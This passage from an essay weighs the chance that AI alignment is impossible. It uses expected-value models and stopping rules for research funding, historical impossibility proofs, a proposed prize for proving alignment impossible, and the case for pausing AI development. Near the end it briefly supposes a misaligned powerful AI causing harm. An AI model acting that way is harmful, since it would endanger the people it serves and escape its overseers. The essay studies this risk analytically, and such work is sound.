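The rule doesn't help a forecaster, who has to choose a probability either way. Usually the only convincing proof that a problem is solvable is a solution. So the lack of a proof that alignment is solvable is mostly the same fact as the lack of a solution, which a forecaster who has updated on years of failure has already counted. Computer scientists also don't follow Yampolskiy's rule as strictly as he suggests. People spent decades looking for a fast and certain test for prime numbers before anyone had proved, without relying on an unproved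 hypothesis, that one existed. The first such proof was the test itself, which three Indian computer scientists found in 2002.

Yampolskiy quotes an older reply from Yudkowsky, that anyone who calls friendly AI impossible "dares to quantify over every possible mind design". Those designs include human minds, and some people are kind and would like to be kinder, so intelligence and good intentions can go together. This doesn't show that they would stay together in a mind far more capable than ours, or that we could build a mind with both on purpose. Yampolskiy considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later work, so it is hard to derive a value of m from his conclusion for the systems companies are building now.

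### Christiano's argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects people to find out fairly soon whether a hard problem has a solution. In an interview on 13 August 2019, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says that if you make up algorithm problems at random, many will be impossible. Many of the others will take a year to solve, and many of the rest will take ten or a hundred. He thinks it's rare for a problem to need an enormous effort when nobody can prove it impossible, especially if it is *clean*, meaning that it has a short and exact statement.

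AI Impacts' summary puts this more firmly than Christiano did, describing problems as either "solvable within 100 years, or provably impossible". In the interview he allows for exceptions, such as factoring large numbers, where people have made gradual progress for a long time without a complete solution. The Riemann hypothesis was another exception, since it was clean and solvable but took 167 years.

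Christiano concludes that alignment is reasonably likely to be easy. If it turns out to be really hard, he thinks the most likely reason is that "all the clean statements of the problem are impossible". A messier version, such as getting acceptable behaviour nearly all the time, could still be achievable with a lot of work. He says it would be "not necessarily that damning" to learn that no method works perfectly for arbitrarily capable AI.

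On this view, the impossibility theorems are some evidence that alignment is hard, because you would expect them if the clean versions of the problem had no solution. They are much weaker evidence that nobody will ever solve it. Suppose you thought that, if alignment is solvable, there was an even chance of a perfect method. A proof that no perfect method exists would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of alignment never being solved. If you never expected a perfect method, the ratio would be close to 1.

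Christiano also gives little weight to early failures. In his experience, people often make no progress on a problem at first and then solve it after ten years of effort. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more pessimistic, but it still says alignment is more plausibly as hard as the Apollo programme than as hard as P versus NP.

Christiano argues that if a clean problem is impossible, someone may well prove it, so the lack of a proof is some reason for hope. This argument works less well for the messy versions. "Good behaviour in practice" is too vague for anyone to prove impossible, so people could keep failing at it without ever learning why. Suppose that an unsolvable version would have a 90% chance of still being open today, and a solvable one a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and m rises from 10% to 14%, even without an impossibility proof. These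 probabilities are made up, as Christiano warned that his were in the interview.

### Von Neumann's proof

Physicists had a similar argument about an impossibility proof. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists suspected that unknown properties, called *hidden variables*, fix each result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann, a leading mathematician, published a proof that seemed to rule out hidden variables.

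Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, trace the failure to one of von Neumann's four assumptions, that the average of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure both at once. This is true of ordinary quantum states, but he also required it of the hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result.

The spin of an electron shows why von Neumann's assumption is too strong. In suitable units, measuring the spin along any direction gives either +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics treats the sum of the spins along north and east as √2 times the spin along north-east, so measuring the sum gives √2 or −√2. If hidden variables fixed all three results, each average would equal the fixed result. Von Neumann's assumption would then require two numbers, each +1 or −1, to add up to √2 or −√2, but they can only add up to −2, 0 or 2. This rules out hidden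 variables only if the averages must add up for each electron, and a hidden-variable theory only needs them to add up over many electrons.

The philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann pointed this out in 1935, writing that "von Neumann's proof stands or falls with this assumption". Reichenberger (2024), in *Grete Hermann's ethical philosophy of physics*, recounts the usual story that physicists and philosophers largely ignored Hermann for more than 30 years, but warns against turning her into a legend. In 1952 David Bohm published a working theory with hidden variables. John Bell said of Bohm's papers, "I saw the impossible done". In 1966 Bell made the same criticism as Hermann, without knowing of hers. He then proved a better theorem that used the assumption only for quantities that people can measure together.

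*Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) defends von Neumann, arguing that the proof is valid and that he claimed only that any theory with hidden variables must differ from quantum mechanics in a basic way. Bohm's theory does differ, since measurements in it do not generally reveal properties that particles already had. Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann overlooked the possibility of dropping the faulty assumption, and that he wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for hidden variables to exist. Their account of what went wrong seems stronger. But on either reading, the proof ruled out much less than its later reputation suggested.

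We can't estimate how often impossibility proofs mislead people from one famous case, but this one shows that a valid proof can mislead through its assumptions. Von Neumann's derivation follows from his assumptions, so a proof-checking program would have accepted it. The same could happen with a future proof that alignment is impossible. If you were certain of its logic but saw a 20% chance that one of its assumptions didn't fit real AI systems, m would be 80% + 20% × 10%, or 82%.

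## Is further research worth doing if the problem may be impossible?

Another year of research is worth paying for if the chance of a solution that year, multiplied by the benefit of having one, is greater than the year's cost. After n years of failure, the expected gain from one more year is

(1 − m_n) × h_n × B − c

where B is the benefit of a solution, c is the cost of a year's work, and h_n is the hazard rate in the solvable case.

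Suppose a solution would be worth $1 billion, a year of work costs $10 million, and the hazard rate is 2% a year if the problem can be solved. If the problem is certain to be solvable, a year of work has an expected benefit of $20 million. If there is a 20% chance that nobody will ever solve it, the expected benefit falls by a fifth to $16 million, and the work is still worth funding. The net gain falls by 40%, from $10 million to $6 million, because the cost stays the same.

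A reduction of a fifth is small compared with the usual uncertainty about how hard a problem is. Two forecasters with first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 disagree tenfold about the benefit of the first year. For impossibility to make that much difference, its probability m would have to be 90%.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

In 2014 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to value work on a problem when nobody knows its difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the difficulty is the total amount of resources that a solution takes. Below that amount you have nothing, and once you reach it you have the whole solution. Cotton-Barratt treats every doubling of total spending as equally likely to bring success, between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance of success by the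 time total spending reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If x is 1 researcher-year and y is 10,000, going from 10 researcher-years to 20 has a 7.5% chance of bringing the solution, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. The second doubling costs a hundred times as much.

This version assumes that a solution exists. In the comments below the essay, a reader asked how long Cotton-Barratt would expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that if a task is possible with probability p, the value of working on it is "exactly p times" what it would be if you were sure it was possible. That is right for the benefit, but the work uses the same resources whether or not the task is possible.

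Cotton-Barratt also suggests using your best current estimate of p without working out how failure will change it. This is enough to decide about the coming year, but a plan for many years has to allow for m rising. If the problem is solvable, the chance of having no solution by the time spending reaches z is ln(y/z)/ln(y/x), which replaces S(n) in the updating formula. The table uses the same limits and a starting m of 20%.

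| Researcher-years spent without success | m | Chance that the next researcher-year succeeds | The same chance if the problem were certainly solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 1 in 690 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 9,000 | 96% | 1 in 21,700 | 1 in 950 |

A forecaster who is certain the problem will be solved grows more hopeful near the upper limit, because little time is left for that to happen. A forecaster who puts 20% on "never" loses hope instead. The last row therefore depends heavily on the upper limit, which is a guess.

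An extra dollar usually affects when people solve a problem more than whether they do. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt reasons that if the world spends R dollars a year on a problem, one more dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. If having the solution is worth A a year, and spending grows steadily, the dollar is worth roughly

p × A / (R × ln(y/z))

where z is total spending so far and p is the chance of success before spending reaches y.

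For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is now. On these guesses, an extra dollar brings $22 of benefit. Lowering the 50% chance to 40%, to allow for impossibility, reduces the benefit to $17. If instead the 50% chance is reached only when total spending is 10,000 times what it is now, the benefit is $11.

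Making fusion a hundred times harder only halves the value of researching it, because the formula uses the logarithm of the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt thinks this term will rarely change the answer by much more than a factor of ten. The effect of m, the chance that the problem is impossible, has no such limit. Raising m from 99% to 99.9% divides the value by ten, and raising it to 99.99% divides it by ten again. This is why research on a perpetual motion machine isn't worth funding, however valuable the machine would be.

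### When to stop

Most economic models of research races assume that firms know the rate at which research succeeds. In *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, Hussain credits Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991) with pointing out that this amounts to assuming the innovation is feasible. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), Malueg and Tsutsui modelled firms that don't know the rate and think it may be zero. As time passes without success, these firms become more pessimistic, cut their research and may drop out.

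The decision is simplest for a single funder. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, consider a project that succeeds at a constant rate if it is good and never succeeds if it is bad. Call the rate r, and suppose that success brings a benefit B at once and each year of work costs c. A year is worth paying for as long as (1 − m)rB is greater than c. The funder should therefore stop when the chance that the problem is solvable falls to

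1 − m = c/(rB)

A funder needs to look only one year ahead, because every failure raises m. If this year's research isn't worth funding, research in later years will be worth even less.

In the example above, r is 0.02 and B is 100 times c, so the threshold is 1/(0.02 × 100), or 50%. If the funder starts with an 80% chance that the problem is solvable, you can work out how long to continue:

1. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1 that the problem is solvable.
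2. A solvable problem survives n years of work with probability e^(−0.02n), so n years of failure multiply the odds by this number.
3. The odds have to fall to 1 to 1, which takes ln(4)/0.02, or about 69 years.

A starting chance of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, and the odds take ln(19)/0.02, or about 147 years, to reach the threshold. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) derives the same expression for the total amount of research people do before giving up.

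| Benefit divided by yearly cost | Stop when the chance of solvability falls to | Years of work, starting from 80% | Years of work, starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | none | 67 |
| 100 | 50% | 69 | 147 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 217 | 294 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 334 | 412 |

A funder who follows this rule will sometimes abandon a solvable problem. Out of 100 problems, each with an 80% chance of being solvable and a benefit of 100 times the yearly cost, you would expect researchers to solve 60 within the 69 years. They would give up on the other 40, half of which they could have solved with more time.

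The possibility of failure costs much more over a whole programme than in its first year. If the problem is certainly solvable, research takes 50 years and costs $500 million on average, which leaves a net gain of $500 million from the $1 billion benefit. If there is a 20% chance that the problem is impossible, the expected net gain is only $161 million, even if the funder plans to stop at the best time, after 69 years. The funder pays for all 69 years of useless work if the problem is impossible, and may stop too soon if it isn't. Planning to continue for 250 years would produce an expected loss of $103 million.

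### Changing the assumptions

These calculations leave out discounting, by-products, partial progress and new tools. They also assume that the funder knows r and that r stays constant, which is probably the least realistic assumption. If the hazard starts at 2% and falls with failure as in Davidson's priors, the funder should stop after 50 years even if the problem is certainly solvable, because the yearly chance of success has fallen to 1%. A 20% starting chance of impossibility shortens this to 23 years. The chance of impossibility, m, has then risen to only 27%, so the funder stops mostly because the problem looks hard, not because it looks impossible.

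The rule can also stop research too early if the chance of success is rising. Someone searching a desk may reasonably open a few unpromising drawers to get to the last ones, where the chance per drawer is higher. A new tool can also suddenly raise r or lower c. If the cost of a year's work falls to a hundredth of what it was, the threshold in the example drops from 50% to 0.5%. AI agents can now attempt an open Erdős problem for a few hundred dollars, so it may be worth retrying many problems that people sensibly gave up on.

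Discounting makes the programme less valuable but does not change Bergemann and Hege's threshold, because the cost and the possible benefit fall in the same year. Discounting raises the threshold if results come late. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) gives 7.3 years as the median time from a drug's first human trial to its approval. In the paper's model, a lag multiplies the threshold by e raised to the discount rate times the lag. With a 5% discount rate, a 7.3-year lag would raise the threshold in the example from 50% to 72% and reduce the amount of research worth funding from 69 years to 22.

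Research can also shrink gradually instead of stopping. In Hussain's model, each firm's first dollars are its most productive, so a firm scales its effort in proportion to 1 − m. When m is 50%, it does half as much research as it would if it knew the problem was solvable, and spends a quarter as much. Hussain says that firms in Malueg and Tsutsui's model drop out at a definite date only because they pay a fixed cost for every year they stay in the race.

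Hussain's example of the gradual pattern is cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced energy from nuclear fusion at room temperature. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment and most failed. Research declined, but a few scientists continued. Such a small, cheap effort can be reasonable even when the chance of success is very low and would not justify a large programme.

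### Why research may stop too early

When several groups work on the same problem, each group's failed attempts use up its own resources but inform all the groups. This gives every group a reason to let the others do the work. Keller and colleagues use the example of health authorities testing a new drug that may be better than the old one or useless. Suppose there are ten authorities, the new drug is twice as valuable as the old one if it works, and the discount rate equals the success rate. If the authorities decided together, they would continue until the chance that the drug works fell to 8%. If they decide separately and all follow the same strategy, they stop at 33%, just as a single authority would on its own. If the chance starts at 80%, cooperation would produce about 80% more research than deciding separately.

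Bergemann and Hege find another reason for stopping early. Their researcher controls the money and could spend it on themselves, so the investor has to offer a share of the prize large enough to make honest work more attractive than that. This doubles the chance of solvability at which the investor stops. If the benefit is 200 times the yearly cost and r is 2%, research should continue until that chance falls to 25%, after 124 years of work. An investor who can see but can't enforce how the researcher spends the money stops at 50%, after 69 years' worth of work, and releases the money more and more slowly before then.

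Competition can work the other way, because other people's failures drive away rivals. Klein and colleagues describe the choice facing Didier Queloz when he began a PhD in 1992, after astronomers had searched for years without finding planets around other stars. The chance of finding one looked lower than it had a decade earlier, but fewer teams were looking. In 1995, Queloz and Michel Mayor announced the first planet found around a Sun-like star.

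The stopping rule counts only complete success, but partial success is also evidence. In Choi's model, a firm that sees a rival complete an early stage learns that the project is easier than it feared. A programme should therefore continue for longer than its age alone suggests if it has passed several milestones that an impossible project would probably have failed.

### What is it worth to know that a problem is impossible?

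In the $1 billion example, knowing at the start whether the problem was solvable would be worth up to $239 million to the funder, or almost 24 years of research costs. There is a 20% chance that the problem is impossible, in which case the funder would avoid 69 years of wasted work. That saving is worth $139 million on average. The other $100 million comes from solvable problems that the funder would otherwise have abandoned after 69 years.

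In *Startups and Upstarts*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) describe a race in which a new firm knows less than an established one about whether an innovation is feasible, yet wins more often. They still find that the information has positive value.

A search for an impossibility proof is less useful than this ideal adviser, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that the problem is solvable. The search is valuable mainly because finding a proof would let people move to a weaker goal or a different policy. Suppose a government can either fund research that is worth $100 billion if a problem is fully solvable and nothing otherwise, or choose a fallback worth $40 billion in either case. There is a 20% chance that a full solution is impossible.

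1. Without more information, the full solution is worth 80% × $100 billion, or $80 billion. The government chooses it over the fallback.
2. If the government could find out for certain, it would choose the full solution 80% of the time and the fallback 20% of the time. The average is $88 billion, so perfect information is worth $8 billion.
3. Suppose instead that a study has a 30% chance of finding a proof if the full solution is impossible. The overall chance of a proof is 6%, and it lets the government gain $40 billion that it would have missed. The study is worth $2.4 billion.
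4. Now suppose that if the problem is solvable, there is a 5% chance that experts accept a wrong proof. The overall chance of this mistake is 4%, and each mistake costs $60 billion. The average loss is $2.4 billion, which cancels the whole value of the study.

The last step shows how much the study's value depends on checking the proof. If experts accept a wrong proof only 1% of the time, the loss is $0.5 billion and the study is still worth $1.9 billion. A study is also worth nothing if nobody would act differently after reading it, or if the government already prefers the fallback, as it would here if m were above 60%.

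### A prize for proving alignment impossible

Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. The online essay *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* imagines the opposite result, which would have given governments a clear reason to secure the world's uranium, watch for enrichment plants and punish anyone who built one. The essay proposes a prize of about $10 million for a proof that AI alignment is impossible, in the hope that such a proof would create similar pressure to regulate AI companies. If nobody found a proof, the prize would go unpaid, and the attempt might still show researchers which approaches to alignment can't work.

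Raising the prize money would be a small part of the work. Someone would have to define "alignment" and "AGI" exactly, which the proposer expects to be harder than raising $10 million. Experts would also have to judge the entries, and the Paris Academy's 300 papers on squaring the circle suggest that this could take much of their time.

There may also be no proof that alignment is impossible, even if it is impossible in practice, because the cause could be a mixture of engineering limits, commercial pressure and human error that no theorem covers. The proposer accepts this, and compares it to a world in which the atmosphere would ignite but the calculation was too hard to do. A prize that went unclaimed for 20 years would therefore be weak evidence that alignment is possible, though it might reassure people.

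A correct impossibility proof might be too narrow. In the discussion, the proposer explains that the aim is to prove that nobody can guarantee alignment at ever higher levels of intelligence. Such a guarantee is a much stricter goal than good behaviour in practice. One critic replies that people need only one aligned AI, not a method for checking all of them. Another suspects that any proof would apply only to a particular design, just as a proof that atom bombs are too dangerous to build would leave people free to build hydrogen bombs.

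People could misread such a theorem in either direction. A company could say that the proof's assumptions don't apply to its own systems, and it might be right. Or funders could treat a result about one design as if it applied to the whole field. Something like the second misreading happened after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks called perceptrons could not perform certain tasks. Many researchers took this as a reason to give up on neural networks in general, although networks with more layers can do those tasks. The theorems didn't justify the loss of funding in the 1970s, though historians disagree about how much they contributed to it.

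A wrong proof of impossibility could stop useful work. Judges would have to check its assumptions as well as its logic, since von Neumann's proof about hidden variables misled people because of an assumption.

Several of these problems would be smaller if the prize went to a proof of either answer, as Erdős's prizes did. A reader suggested this, and the proposer agreed, expecting a proof of possibility to speed up work on alignment. For comparison, the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb four years after the United States showed that one would work. The proposer worried only that such a proof might make people feel safe too soon. Smaller prizes for exact questions would probably be better still, such as whether any fast method can guarantee a low failure rate for a specified kind of network. Researchers could answer those without first agreeing on what alignment means.

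### Restricting AI development

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue that AI able to maintain itself can't stay safe, and Ellen wants people to stop trying to build it. Ellen also suggests that funders who have spent tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that a solution exists should spend a few million investigating whether one does. On the figures used here, that seems a sensible hedge even for someone who thinks the two are probably wrong.

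The case for restricting development doesn't depend on a high m. Suppose a misaligned powerful AI would do nine times as much harm as an aligned one would do good. Releasing it is then worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to be aligned. Developers need to have solved the problem by the day of release, so it doesn't help if somebody would have solved it 30 years later. A critic of the prize argues similarly that anyone who could persuade the world to demand a proof of safety before launch would already have won most of the policy argument.

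A forecaster's m matters more for how long a restriction should last. If alignment research has a 2% yearly success rate in the solvable case, a ten-year pause gives it an 18% chance of success when m is zero, 16% when m is 10%, and 2% when m is 90%. Someone with a low m can therefore support a pause to give researchers more time. For someone with a very high m, a pause mostly postpones the danger, and a lasting limit on what companies may build makes more sense, though people would also give up whatever benefits the forbidden systems could have brought.

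These policies can also be combined with more research. A restriction gives alignment researchers extra years, and their results can show when to relax it. If the restriction covers only the most general systems, companies could still build narrower ones that people know how to check.

### When the by-products are worth having

Research can be worthwhile even if its main goal is impossible, because it can produce useful by-products. If each year's by-products are worth v whether or not the problem is solvable, the stopping threshold becomes (c − v)/(rB). In the $1 billion example, by-products worth half the yearly cost would lower the threshold from 50% to 25% and extend the research from 69 years to 124. If the by-products are worth more than the yearly cost, there is never a reason to stop.

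For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. The modern form of the postulate is that through any point not on a given line there is exactly one line parallel to it. No such proof exists, because there are consistent geometries in which the other axioms hold and this one fails. Girolamo Saccheri worked out many theorems of such a geometry in 1733 while trying to show it was absurd. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians began to study these geometries for their own sake, and Einstein later used a more general theory of curved space to describe gravity.

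Partial results in alignment could be useful much sooner than a full solution. If researchers reduce the rate of serious failures from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000, users benefit even if nobody can ever reduce it to zero. Better ways of detecting bad behaviour would help a regulator decide which systems to allow. They would also help people who think alignment is impossible, because a clear demonstration of danger may persuade a government more easily than a theorem.

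By-products can also do harm. Ellen argues that people hoping to build controllable AI helped start and fund the companies now racing to build more powerful systems. If the by-products of a year's work do damage equal to half its cost, the threshold in the example rises to 75%, and the funder should stop after 14 years. This objection seems stronger against research that mainly makes AI systems more useful, and so easier to sell, than against research that helps people find out when those systems are unsafe.
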